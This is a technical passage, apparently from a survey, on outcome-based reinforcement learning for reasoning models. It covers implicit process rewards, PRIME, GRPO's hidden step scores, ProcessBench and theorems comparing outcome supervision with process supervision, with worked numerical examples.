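Chen and colleagues prove that the slow phase eventually ends, but their upper bound on its length may grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern's starting share shrinks. Because this is only an upper bound, training may not take that long. They recommend first fine-tuning the model on good worked solutions, which gives the better patterns a larger starting share. Wen and colleagues give a similar explanation for why DeepSeek trained R1, but not R1-Zero, on example solutions before reinforcement learning.

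The starting share matters even more when two methods are equally successful. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) studies an idealized model of training in which the checker accepts several kinds of solution. If one kind starts out more likely than each of the others, it ends up with all the probability, even though its reward is no higher. A common flawed method that always gives the right answer would therefore displace a rare sound one.

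The pattern theory strongly supports the claim that training selects for success. It supports the claim that training favors sound reasoning only where the most successful pattern is also sound, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether it is.

### A task where training provably leads to step-by-step reasoning

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) examines how training affects individual steps. It studies a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with one layer. Each problem lists the links of two separate one-way paths with n points each and names a starting point on one of them. The model has to find the end of that path. It writes one point at a time until it writes the endpoint of either path, and earns a reward of 1 if that endpoint is the right one.

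Two strategies can earn almost the full reward. The model can follow the links forward one by one, or it can wander back and forth along the correct path until it reaches the end. The second strategy wastes steps but does not lead to wrong answers.

No shortcut works reliably in this task. Each problem assigns the points to the paths at random, so their labels give no clue to the answer. Ran-Milo and colleagues also show, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that when the paths are long, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably name the endpoint immediately or after a fixed number of intermediate steps. In their one-layer model, a response that jumps to a point at least two places nearer to or farther from an end is then equally likely to finish at either endpoint. It therefore succeeds half the time, whereas a response that follows the links always succeeds.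 The task's design thus gives sound reasoning the higher success rate, and no problem has a flawed method that always gives the right answer, as adding the side lengths does for the volume of a 1 by 2 by 3 box.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads to the direct forward strategy if a fixed fraction of the training problems start close to the end of a path. The training time grows no faster than the square of the path length. The trained model then moves forward with a probability as close to 1 as desired, even on problems with longer routes than any it trained on. The proof assumes that the untrained model already moves forward somewhat more often than backward, and that training follows the exact average gradient, without sampling noise. It also requires the remaining training problems to start far from the end, but in experiments problems of medium length did no harm.

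Learning becomes impractical without short problems. If every training problem starts at least a certain fraction of the path's length from the end, the model's behavior barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with n.

Suppose the model jumps 10% of the time and otherwise moves forward. If it starts three links from the end, a correct first step leaves two links to go, and its chance of success is 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.905, compared with 0.5 after a jump. If it starts 50 links from the end, an equally sound first step earns almost no credit, because the model will almost certainly jump later and its chance of success rises only to about 0.503.

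Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on systems of arithmetic equations. After training only on problems of the highest difficulty, level 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. It solved 96.2% when trained instead on an even mix of levels 1 to 15, and 91.6% when trained on a mix of only levels 1 to 10. In a version where each equation depended on just one other, the researchers had a language model examine 100 of the trained model's correct solutions. In 98, the trained model had traced the equations back from the question and then computed the values in order.

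## Step scores derived from final-answer labels

The policy gradient identity describes an average over many responses and does not score individual steps. Scoring steps usually requires a label for each one, either from people or from repeated completions of each partial solution. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, argue that these labels are unnecessary, because a model trained only to tell right responses from wrong ones already provides a score for every step. Such a score is called an *implicit process reward*.

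### From whole responses to steps

The method compares two language models. The *reference model* stays fixed, while the second model starts as a copy of it and changes during training. The reward for a whole response y is the scaled logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities:

r(y) = β × log [ π_trained(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Here β is a positive constant, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.05. The reward is positive if the trained model is more likely than the reference model to write y.

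Training needs responses that the answer checker has labeled right or wrong. In one version, a logistic function turns r(y) into a predicted probability that the answer is right. To fit the labels, the trained model must make right responses more likely than the reference model does, and wrong ones less likely.

The logarithm turns the product of step probabilities into a sum, so r(y) has one term for each step. Adding up only the first t terms gives a score for the prefix that ends with step t:

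q_t = β × log [ π_trained(first t steps) / π_ref(first t steps) ]

Yuan and colleagues prove that this partial sum also contains information about how the response is likely to end:

q_t = β × log E_ref[ exp(r(y)/β) ]

E_ref averages over all the ways the reference model might continue from the first t steps. The score of a prefix is the log of the average exponentiated final reward.

The proof is short. By definition, exp(r(y)/β) is the ratio π_trained(y)/π_ref(y). For any response that begins with the given steps, this ratio splits into two factors:

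[ π_trained(first t steps) / π_ref(first t steps) ] × [ π_trained(rest) / π_ref(rest) ]

The first factor is the same for every continuation. Averaging the second factor means multiplying it by π_ref(rest) for each continuation and adding up the results. The multiplication cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of π_trained(rest) over all possible continuations, which is 1. The average is therefore the first factor, and β times its logarithm is q_t.

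The score of a single step is the difference between the prefix scores after and before it:

q_t − q_{t−1} = β × log [ π_trained(step t | earlier steps) / π_ref(step t | earlier steps) ]

Yuan and colleagues call q_t an exact expectation of the final reward and identify it with the Q value. Unlike the step value, q_t uses continuations from the reference model, which may not be the model in training, and takes a log-average, which gives extra weight to high rewards. Yuan and colleagues also prove that q_t lies between the average reward and the highest possible one. It approaches the average when β is very large and the maximum when β is close to zero.

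If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, q_t still ranks prefixes by their success rates, but a small β shrinks the differences between their q_t values. Suppose right answers earn a reward 1 higher than wrong ones, and the reference model succeeds 80% of the time from one prefix and 30% from another. The average rewards then differ by 0.5, but with β at 0.05, the q_t values differ by only about 0.05.

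### A two-step example

The reference model here is the earlier one that begins equally often with a sound step, which succeeds 80% of the time, and a flawed one, which succeeds 30% of the time. We set β to 1 to keep the numbers simple. Suppose outcome training has multiplied the probability of every right response by 1.6 and that of every wrong response by about 0.267.

| First step | Answer | Reference probability | Trained probability | Reward | First-step score | Second-step score |
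|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 0.40 | 0.640 | +0.47 | +0.29 | +0.18 |
| Sound | Wrong | 0.10 | 0.027 | −1.32 | +0.29 | −1.61 |
| Flawed | Right | 0.15 | 0.240 | +0.47 | −0.41 | +0.88 |
| Flawed | Wrong | 0.35 | 0.093 | −1.32 | −0.41 | −0.92 |

The trained model begins with the sound step with probability 0.640 + 0.027 = 0.667, compared with 0.5 for the reference model. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.333, and its logarithm is the step's score, +0.29. The theorem gives the same ratio as the average of the exponentiated reward after the sound step, 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.267 = 1.333. Apart from rounding, the two step scores in each row add up to the reward.

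The sound first step scores higher than the flawed one, even though nobody labeled either, because it leads to the right answer more often. If the flawed step also led to the right answer 80% of the time, both would score zero.

The highest score in the table, +0.88, belongs to a second step that reaches the right answer after a flawed start. The step would get this score whether it corrected the mistake or was a second mistake that happened to cancel the first.

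### What outcome training contributes

The proof does not depend on how the second model was trained, so the result holds for any two language models, provided the reference model gives some probability to any text the second can generate. If the second model were trained to produce short responses, its prefix scores would be log-averages of a reward for brevity. Any information the scores contain about correct reasoning therefore has to come from the training data.

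The idea goes back to Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), who studied direct preference optimization (DPO) in *From r to Q*. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses by increasing the log-ratio of the preferred response relative to the other. They showed that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward, if the objective penalizes moving away from a reference model. The training data determine how closely that reward matches the intended one.

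Their evidence that the token scores are useful was qualitative. They took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, then changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The token scores from a DPO-trained model identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. The model was trained on comparisons between summaries, and the errors were factual details, so the example provides little evidence about chains of reasoning.

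Yuan and colleagues extended the result from DPO to other training objectives, including the one with single labeled responses, and tested it on mathematics. They trained scorers on about 33,000 problems with eight responses each. Each scorer then chose among 4, 16 or 64 responses to every test problem, judging each response by its lowest-scoring step. On average across the three models that wrote the responses, the DPO scorer chose a correct answer 50.4% of the time, and the scorer trained on single labels did so 48.4% of the time. A scorer trained on step labels from repeated completions reached 47.8%, and developing it took 38.8 times as much computation as the single-label scorer.

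A scorer does well on this test by finding right answers, whatever the reasoning behind them. Another result from Yuan and colleagues casts doubt on how well the scores capture even the chance of success. In the worked example, training raises the model's own success rate from 55% to 88%, as it must if the reward is higher for right answers. But when their DPO scorer solved problems itself, it got 25.8% right, compared with 45.2% for the model it started from. So training had moved probability toward wrong answers overall, even though the scorer was good at choosing among sampled responses. The theorem averages over every response the reference model might write, including the many for which the log-ratio is evidently a poor guide.

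### Updating the scorer during training

A scorer trained once can become outdated as the model it scores changes, and the model may learn to exploit the scorer's errors. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore updates the scorer throughout reinforcement learning. Its method, PRIME, needs no labels beyond those from the answer checker.

The policy, the scorer and the reference model start as copies of the same model. In each round, the policy writes four responses to each problem and the checker labels them. PRIME discards problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy. The scorer then assigns a score to every token, and the labels that will train the policy also update the scorer. A token's advantage combines the scores from that token to the end of the response with the outcome reward. Each part has a baseline computed from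 the other responses to the same problem.

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PRIME and tested it on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 28.8% before reinforcement learning. After 240 training steps, it was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with outcome rewards alone. With further training, PRIME's average rose to 43.9%. Training with outcome rewards alone took 2.5 times as many steps to reach the same training reward.

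Later results are less favorable. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared PRIME with GRPO using only outcome rewards, on four smaller or similar-sized models. Across five mathematics benchmarks, PRIME's average was higher for both Qwen models (15.2% against 14.5%, and 34.4% against 33.5%) but lower for both Llama models (3.9% against 4.2%, and 9.2% against 9.8%).

Cui and colleagues motivate PRIME partly by the concern that outcome rewards encourage right answers with wrong reasoning, but its step scores do not remove that concern. Without discounting, the scores from a token to the end of the response add up to the score of the whole response minus the score of the prefix before the token. The second term depends only on the prefix, so by the baseline argument it does not change the average update. The first term is a learned score for the whole response,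 which PRIME trains on final answers. PRIME also subtracts a baseline at every token, which adds an effect that depends on length. The step scores can make the updates less noisy, which would help explain the faster training, but they add no information about whether a step is logically valid.

Cui and colleagues also do not assume that rewards should target valid steps. They point out that an incorrect step can contribute to the final answer by ruling out part of the search, which makes it hard to define which steps deserve a reward.

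### Step scores inside GRPO

GRPO produces step scores without a second model whenever several responses in a group begin the same way. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO's update is the same as if each shared prefix had received the average reward of the responses that contain it. Their proof assumes one update per batch and a version of GRPO that does not divide each response's contribution by its length.

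Suppose a group has six responses. Three begin with the same sound step and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The other three begin differently and earn 1, 1 and 0. The six rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −1.

The shared step appears in one right response and two wrong ones, so its total push is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Using the average reward gives the same total. The three responses with the step have an average reward of 1/3, so their average advantage is (1/3 − 1/2)/0.5 = −1/3, and 3 × (−1/3) = −1.

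The average reward of responses that share a prefix estimates the model's chance of success from that prefix. The theorem is thus a version of the policy gradient identity for a single group. The estimate is crude with only three responses, and in this group training makes the sound step less likely because two of the three continuations happened to fail.

Responses in a group often begin with the same tokens. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six responses, and at least two responses overlapped in 99.8% of 6,700 groups. With groups of 36, all 1,100 groups had some overlap. A single shared opening token counts as overlap. The shared portion grew considerably during training as the model's outputs became more alike. After a response diverges from all the others, every token gets that response's own advantage.

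Sullivan and Koller consider these hidden scores flawed because the push on a shared prefix grows with the number of responses that contain it. If the prefix has a positive advantage, the larger push reinforces what the model already does often and discourages exploration. If the advantage is negative, the larger push further suppresses a prefix that may lead to an excellent response. Their modification, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of responses that share the prefix.

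They first tested λ-GRPO on a small artificial task in which a model makes four left-or-right moves. One path earns +1, the paths that share its first move or first two moves earn a negative reward, and all others earn +0.7. In one setting, the negative reward was −1 and applied to all seven other paths with the same first move as the best path. Ordinary GRPO never took the best path in the last 50 training steps, while λ-GRPO took it 75% of the time. If the model moves at random, that first move has an average reward of (1 − 7)/8 = −0.75, compared with +0.7 for the alternative. Penalizing that move was therefore correct given the expected reward under the current model, even though the move was the only way to reach the best path.

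For the same reason, "defect" is a debatable description. The gradient of the success rate gives more weight to steps that the model takes more often, and this weight comes from the number of responses that share a prefix. Removing the weight means no longer following that gradient, though it could still help a rare but better approach survive, since the same weighting causes the slow phase in Chen and colleagues' theory of reasoning patterns.

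On five mathematics benchmarks, λ-GRPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.4% to 55.8%. When training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the average rose from 53.9% to 57.4%. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average rose from 8.4% to 10.0% without the penalty and fell from 10.0% to 9.7% with it.

### Whether the scores find reasoning errors

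Testing whether reasoning is sound requires someone to examine the steps, because choosing right answers and improving benchmark accuracy measure only success. ProcessBench, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, contains solutions by various language models to problems from four mathematics datasets, ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Each solution is labelled with the position of its first erroneous step or as entirely correct.

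A scorer has to find that first error or report that there is none. The usual measure is F1, here the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on correct solutions. A scorer that never reports an error has 100% accuracy on correct solutions but an F1 of zero. Accuracies of 80% and 20% give an F1 of 32.

Gao and colleagues trained several implicit scorers and tested them on ProcessBench. They also trained a scorer of their own, which learns the value of each prefix directly:

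| Starting model | Single outcome labels | DPO | Prefix values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 27.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 30.0 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

The first two scorers, which use the log-ratio of whole responses, find errors poorly, especially when they start from small models. This weakness does not show in how well they choose among responses. With Qwen3-8B, the single-label scorer and the prefix-value scorer averaged 46.7% and 46.8% at choosing among responses, but their F1 scores differed by 3.4 points.

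Gao and colleagues attribute the weakness to a mismatch between training and use. Training depends only on a response's total score, while finding an error requires the scores of individual steps. Many different sets of step scores add up to the same total, so some of the score may come from formatting or other features that happen to accompany right answers.

This is consistent with the theorem, which fixes every prefix score exactly, but in terms of the rewards of all possible continuations. Training data contain very few of those continuations. In the two-step example, suppose every response in the data has either a sound step and a right answer or a flawed step and a wrong answer. A different trained model could begin with the sound step 75% of the time and then succeed 85% of the time, and after the flawed step it could fail 37% of the time. It would give both kinds of response in the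 data the same rewards as before, so nothing in the data would correct it. Yet its first-step scores would be +0.41 and −0.69 instead of +0.29 and −0.41, and it would give a positive reward to a sound step followed by a wrong answer.

Low scores on ProcessBench also partly reflect an unfamiliar format. Gao and colleagues trained their scorers on responses with explicitly tagged actions such as "assess" and "verify", which ProcessBench solutions do not have. The format cannot explain the whole difference between the scorers, because the prefix-value scorer was trained on the same kind of responses.

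Gao and colleagues' remedy is to train the scorer on every prefix of a response. Each prefix is labelled "right" if the response ends in the right answer and "wrong" otherwise. The scorer learns to predict this label from the prefix's log-ratio, averaged over its tokens. Because the same prefix can continue in different ways, the best prediction is the proportion of continuations that reach the right answer. Gao and colleagues also push the scores for the two labels apart and balance the data, so they interpret the result as a score for ranking prefixes, not as an exact probability. The score of a step comes from the change between one prefix and the next.

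The improved scorer still provides little information about single tokens. On 2,500 possible next tokens in partial solutions, the prefix value itself distinguished continuations that succeeded from those that failed with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the change in value caused by the token had a correlation of only 0.02 with the outcome. A weak correlation is expected because each outcome came from a single continuation and one token rarely determines whether a long solution succeeds. Even so, adding the scores to GRPO raised average benchmark accuracy from 14.5% to 16.3% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 33.5% to 36.3% for Qwen3-8B.

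Another experiment suggests that a scorer benefits from different training for locating errors than for recognizing right answers. When Gao and colleagues gave more weight to early prefixes in training, the Qwen3-0.6B scorer's F1 for locating errors rose from 39.1 to 40.1, but its accuracy in choosing among responses to one set of problems fell from 45.2% to 43.1%. Giving more weight to late prefixes lowered the F1 to 37.2 and raised the accuracy to 46.5%.

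Better estimates of success help to find errors, presumably because most errors make a right answer less likely. But Gao and colleagues state that their scorer estimates eventual success, not the correctness of steps. They acknowledge that a prefix with an early mistake gets the label "right" whenever the solution still reaches the right answer.

A perfect scorer of this kind would therefore still miss some errors. In the cube problem, multiplying and adding the sides of the box raise the chance of success equally, so both steps would get the same score, even though the addition would count as the first error on ProcessBench. Implicit process rewards estimate how much a step changes the chance of a right answer, so they can detect a flawed step only if the flaw lowers that chance.

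## Theorems comparing outcome supervision with process supervision

Having people label every step costs more than checking final answers, and whether the labels are worth the extra money depends partly on how much more a learner can get from them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that if the data cover the relevant steps well, outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision, meaning that the extra factor grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps.

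### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues assume that every step has a true reward, which depends only on the step and the state in which the model takes it. Process data contain each of these rewards, while outcome data contain only their sum, which lies between 0 and 1. A fixed policy has already produced all the responses, and the learner has to use them to find a better policy.

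In a simple example, a model gets a worksheet with 20 boxes. It counts the unit cubes in each box by either multiplying or adding the lengths, and each right count earns 1/20. Process data show which boxes the model got right, while outcome data show only the total score. Totals can still reveal the value of a single step. If multiplying works for box 7 and adding does not, worksheets where the model multiplies for that box will score 1/20 higher on average than those where it adds, provided that its choices for the other boxes are unrelated.

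The method of Jia and colleagues applies this idea generally. It splits the outcome data in half and uses one half to find the reward function whose step rewards add up most nearly to the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in step rewards for the other half, and passes the result to any algorithm designed for process data. With high probability, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's by at most about

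ε_alg + H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R|/δ) / n )

Here ε_alg is the error of the algorithm itself, H is the number of steps, n is the number of responses, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures coverage and is larger when the data cover the steps of other policies less well. To keep the second term below ε, n must grow in proportion to H³C/ε², so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many responses.

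Some problems need at least about C/ε² responses even with process data, so the two requirements differ by no more than a power of H, ignoring the logarithm. When Jia and colleagues adapted ARMOR, an existing process-data algorithm, to outcome data, the number of responses needed for its guarantee rose by a factor of H³, which is 1,000 for 10 steps and a million for 100. This factor compares two guarantees, not two measured requirements, and a better proof might shrink it. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms. When coverage is good, their theorem rules out an exponential gap, but not a polynomial one large enough to matter in practice.

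### Two kinds of coverage

The theorem uses *state-action coverage*. For every state and every step available there, divide the probability that the new policy reaches the state and takes the step by the probability that the data-collecting policy did so. The coverage coefficient is the largest of these ratios. *Trajectory coverage* uses the same ratio for whole responses:

C_state-action = max of P_new(state, step) / P_data(state, step)

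C_trajectory = max of P_new(whole response) / P_data(whole response)

Suppose a worksheet has 20 boxes. The data-collecting policy multiplies or adds with equal probability in each box, and the new policy always multiplies. If the state records only which box comes next, the state-action coefficient is 2, because the new policy multiplies with probability 1 and the old one with probability 0.5. The trajectory coefficient is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, because the old policy multiplies in all 20 boxes with probability 1/2²⁰.

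Earlier analyses of outcome data relied on trajectory coverage, which is one reason researchers expected outcome supervision to be exponentially harder than process supervision. The new bound does not require trajectory coverage.

For a language model, however, the state is usually the whole text so far. The state at box 20 then includes the method used for each of the first 19 boxes, so the last state and step together make up the entire response, and the state-action coefficient is also 1,048,576. Jia and colleagues note, in discussing DPO, that state-action coverage essentially reduces to trajectory coverage in the token-level setting. The theorem remains true there, but its guarantee can be exponentially weak, so it does not show that outcome supervision is efficient for long texts. Standard guarantees for process data use the same coefficient and weaken too.

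### Why errors in the learned rewards mostly cancel

A learned reward function can match every total in the data and still be wrong about individual steps. It might give one step 0.3 too much and a later step 0.3 too little. A new policy could then follow the overvalued step with a different one, and the errors would no longer cancel. Jia and colleagues limit this danger with their Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. Up to a constant, it states that

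average squared error of totals under the new policy ≤ H³ × C_state-action × average squared error of totals in the data

For example, suppose a state has two routes in and two routes out. The learned rewards are off by +0.3 on the first route in and −0.3 on the second, and by −0.3 on the first route out and +0.3 on the second. If every response in the data takes the first route both times or the second route both times, the errors cancel and every total is exact. If a new policy takes the first route in and the second route out, its total is off by 0.6.

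The proof excludes this case by assuming that what happens after a state depends only on the state, not on how the model reached it. The data then include all four combinations of the two routes into the state and the two routes out, and the mixed combinations reveal the error. The totals can be right for all four only if both routes in have the same error and both routes out have the opposite error.

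So if a state appears often in the data, every route to it accumulates nearly the same error, which we can call the state's offset. The error of a single step must then be close to the offset of the state it leads to minus the offset of the state it leaves. When we add up the step errors in a response, the offsets cancel, even if the new policy combines steps in a way that never occurred in the data.

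The argument fails at states where the accumulated error varies a lot. These states must be rare in the data, or the totals would be visibly wrong. The new policy reaches them at most C_state-action times as often as they appear in the data.

This also explains why the lemma no longer helps when the state is the full text. The two routes then produce different texts, and therefore different states, so the data need not contain the mixed combinations. With a shorter state, such as a list of the results established so far, the data would contain them again, but only if the model's later steps depended on nothing but that state.

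### Advantages can serve as rewards, but step values cannot

The second result of Jia and colleagues concerns step scores that come from completing partial solutions. They prove that, for any policy μ, good or bad, if each step's reward is its advantage under μ, then the policy with the highest total of these rewards is also the best policy under the original reward.

For text with a single reward at the end, the proof takes two lines. A step's advantage is μ's chance of success after the step minus its chance before. When we add up these changes over a whole response, all the intermediate chances cancel:

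sum of advantages = final reward − μ's chance of success at the start

The last term is the same for every response to a problem, so subtracting it does not change which policy is best. The general proof uses the performance difference lemma, an older result that gives the same relation for expected rewards when transitions can be random.

In the cube problem with the 1 by 2 by 3 box, the model's chance of success is 0.72 at the start, 0.9 after "6 cubes fill the box" and 1 after a correct subtraction. Response A, which multiplies, earns 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28, and so does Response B, which adds. Responses C and D each total −0.72. Rewarding advantages spreads the final reward over the steps without favoring sound reasoning.

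Jia and colleagues give a counterexample in which the rewards are raw step values. The first step leads to situation b or c, and the second is a good or bad finish. The policy μ goes to b and would choose the bad finish in either situation, so under μ the step to b has a value of 0 and the step to c has a value of 1/2.

| Path | True reward | Sum of step values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
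| b, good finish | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| b, bad finish | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| c, good finish | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| c, bad finish | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A learner that maximizes the sum of step values goes to c and gets 2/3 instead of 1. The value of the step to c already includes the reward that μ would earn afterward, and the second step's value counts that reward again.

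This is consistent with the policy gradient identity, in which Q is the full credit for a step. When Q is instead used as the reward, a standard algorithm credits each step with that step's reward plus all later rewards, so it counts the same success repeatedly.

### Progress as judged by another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, had already proposed advantages as process rewards. They call a step's change in the chance of success its *progress*, and they measure it with a separate policy, the *prover*, which completes the partial solutions. A step's credit in training is

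step value under the model in training + α × advantage under the prover

where α sets the weight of the prover's judgment.

Using the model as its own prover would achieve nothing on average because, after subtracting a baseline, the credit would be (1 + α) times the model's own advantage, which points in the same direction as the plain outcome reward. An extremely strong or weak prover does not help either, because if it succeeds from every partial solution, or from none, every step has an advantage near zero.

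A useful prover lies in between. One option is to let the model try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. Suppose the model succeeds 30% of the time after one step and 10% after another. With four attempts, the rates rise to 76% and 34%, so the difference grows from 20 to 42 points. With 32 attempts, both rates are close to 100% and the difference shrinks to about 3 points. Setlur and colleagues found that moderate values of K worked best. Even a prover weaker than the model can help, as long as it distinguishes between steps and its advantages correlate with the model's own.

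They trained scorers to predict this progress and tested them with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Adding progress rewards to outcome scores in reinforcement learning made training five to six times as sample-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6%. Earlier process rewards with automatic labels had gained only 1–2%.

Jia and colleagues present their theorem as support for this approach, but the theorem treats advantages as rewards that accumulate over later steps, whereas the formula above gives a step only its own prover advantage. This difference matters in the two-step example. If μ is the prover and the model in training always chooses the good finish, the step to b gets a credit of 1 and the step to c gets 2/3 + α/2. Training then favors c whenever α exceeds 2/3, even though b is better. The requirement that the prover's advantages correlate with the model's is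 meant to exclude such provers, and the theorem does not replace it.

Setlur and colleagues argue that process rewards should improve final accuracy rather than measure soundness, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. In the cube problem, a progress reward would be higher for multiplying than for adding only if the prover was less likely to succeed after the addition.

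### When the learner gathers its own data

Jia and colleagues' main theorem assumes a fixed dataset, but reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's keeps sampling new responses. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses what to try next. They measure difficulty by *coverability*. Each dataset has a state-action coefficient for the policy it covers worst, and coverability is the smallest value of that coefficient over all possible datasets. For the worksheet, coverability is 2 if the state is only the box number, and 2²⁰ if the state is the full text and the learner considers every sequence of methods.

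Their algorithm looks for a reward function and a value function that fit the totals seen so far and predict a high reward, then tries the corresponding policy. Apart from a factor for the complexity of the candidate functions, it needs about

coverability × H³ / ε²

responses to come within ε of the best policy. This is about H times the requirement of a comparable algorithm with process rewards, so Chen, Jia and colleagues call the two kinds of feedback "almost" statistically equivalent under bounded coverability. They also give a simpler algorithm for problems where a step always leads to the same next state, as it does when a model adds a step to a text. Neither algorithm resembles GRPO, which does not search for promising policies in this way.

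Fitting the reward function first and then choosing a policy can fail. Suppose the first step always earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for option 1 and 0.19 for option 2. A wrong reward function assigns 0 to the first step, 0.38 to option 1 and 0.39 to option 2. Both functions predict a total of 0.39 for option 2, so a learner that adopts the wrong one keeps choosing option 2 and never receives a total that contradicts it, even though option 1 would earn 0.40.

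### A problem where totals hide almost everything

Chen, Jia and colleagues also prove that the near-equivalence has limits. Their example has only two steps and a hidden direction in a space with d dimensions. The learner's first step is to choose a direction from a long list that includes the hidden one. Let x be the similarity between the chosen and hidden directions, which is 1 if they are identical and at most 2/3 otherwise. The average rewards are

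first step: (1 + x + bonus) / 3

second step: (1 − x) / 3

total: (2 + bonus) / 3

The bonus is 1/3 for the hidden direction and zero for every other direction. With process rewards, each attempt gives a noisy measurement of x, because the second reward depends on x. Existing algorithms can find the hidden direction from these measurements in about d²/ε² attempts. But x cancels in the total reward, and every wrong choice has the same average total of 2/3, so a wrong guess doesn't help the learner decide where to look next.

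The list of directions can grow exponentially with the dimension d. When d is 100, it can hold more than 600 million directions. The learner has to try a large share of them, so the number of attempts outcome supervision needs grows exponentially with d.

The positive result still holds, because coverability in this problem is at least as large as the list. The example shows that process rewards can have a simple structure that makes learning fast, and that this structure can disappear when the rewards are summed. The example is artificial, since the reward at the second step exactly cancels the part of the first step's reward given for being close. It also has no bearing on soundness, because the same policy is best under both kinds of feedback.

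*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a smaller gap in the number of labelled examples a verifier needs. For chains of n steps, outcome labels require about n/log n times as many examples as step labels, under a condition the paper calls chain non-redundancy. The measured ratio for 20-step chains was 6.7. This gap is consistent with Jia and colleagues' polynomial bound.

### How evidence about early steps fades

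In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) asks how many final outcomes are needed to tell whether an early step was valid. The analysis tracks the meaning of a partial solution, such as the values derived so far, instead of its exact wording. Valid and invalid steps may lead to different meanings at first, but later steps can make those meanings the same again, for instance when the model corrects a mistake or makes a new one.

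Emadi assumes that each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical difference between the two cases, with η below 1. If the difference is Δ² immediately after step t, then H − t steps later it is at most η^(H−t) × Δ². When this quantity is at most 1, any test that distinguishes the cases with a total error of at most ε needs

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

outcomes. The number grows exponentially with the distance from the step to the end.

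Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each later step switches it from one to the other with probability 5%. Then η is 0.81. After 20 steps, a solution that began on track is 12 percentage points more likely to end on track than one that began off track. After 50 steps, the difference is only half a percentage point, and detecting it takes more than 500 times as many outcomes as detecting the difference after 20 steps.

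Solving the formula for distance gives the *critical horizon*, the greatest distance at which one can still tell from a given number of outcomes whether a step was valid. With η at 0.9 and Δ² at 0.1, the critical horizon for a million outcomes is about 110 steps, and doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven. Lowering η to 0.7 reduces the horizon for a million outcomes to 32 steps.

These results do not contradict the polynomial bounds, because Emadi considers a setting where the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their relevance to language models depends mainly on η. If different partial solutions never converged on the same later states, η could be 1 and no information would fade. The main tests used artificial chains with a known η, and the measured decay closely matched the formula.

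Emadi also argues that sampling more continuations helps only to a limited extent. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, any number of continuations gives at most as much information as five independent ones. This limit applies when judging a type of step across many prefixes, some of which are easier to finish than others. For a single prefix, independently sampled continuations have uncorrelated outcomes, so each adds a full sample to the estimate of that prefix's value.

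Even with perfect labels for the validity of each step, a reward designer must choose how to combine them. A model whose steps are each valid with an independent probability of 99% writes 99 valid steps out of 100 on average, but only 37% of its 100-step solutions are valid throughout. Adding the labels gives a nearly sound solution almost as much reward as a fully sound one. Multiplying them rewards only fully sound solutions, but the signal is very weak early in training. At 95% validity per step, the gradient for 100-step solutions is about 0.6% as large as with addition.

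### What the theorems count as a flaw

The equivalence results assume that the outcome is the sum of the same step rewards that process supervision would reveal. Jia and colleagues say one advantage of process supervision is that it can correct a model that makes a mistake midway but still reaches the right answer. This advantage cannot arise in their formal model. A mistake that lowers the reward for its step also lowers the total unless later steps make up for it. If the total does not fall, an optimal policy may make the mistake.

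Labels that score soundness need not add up to the answer checker's result, so they do not fit the assumption of summed rewards. The equivalence results therefore do not show that final answers can replace such labels. The same mismatch limits He and colleagues' theorem.

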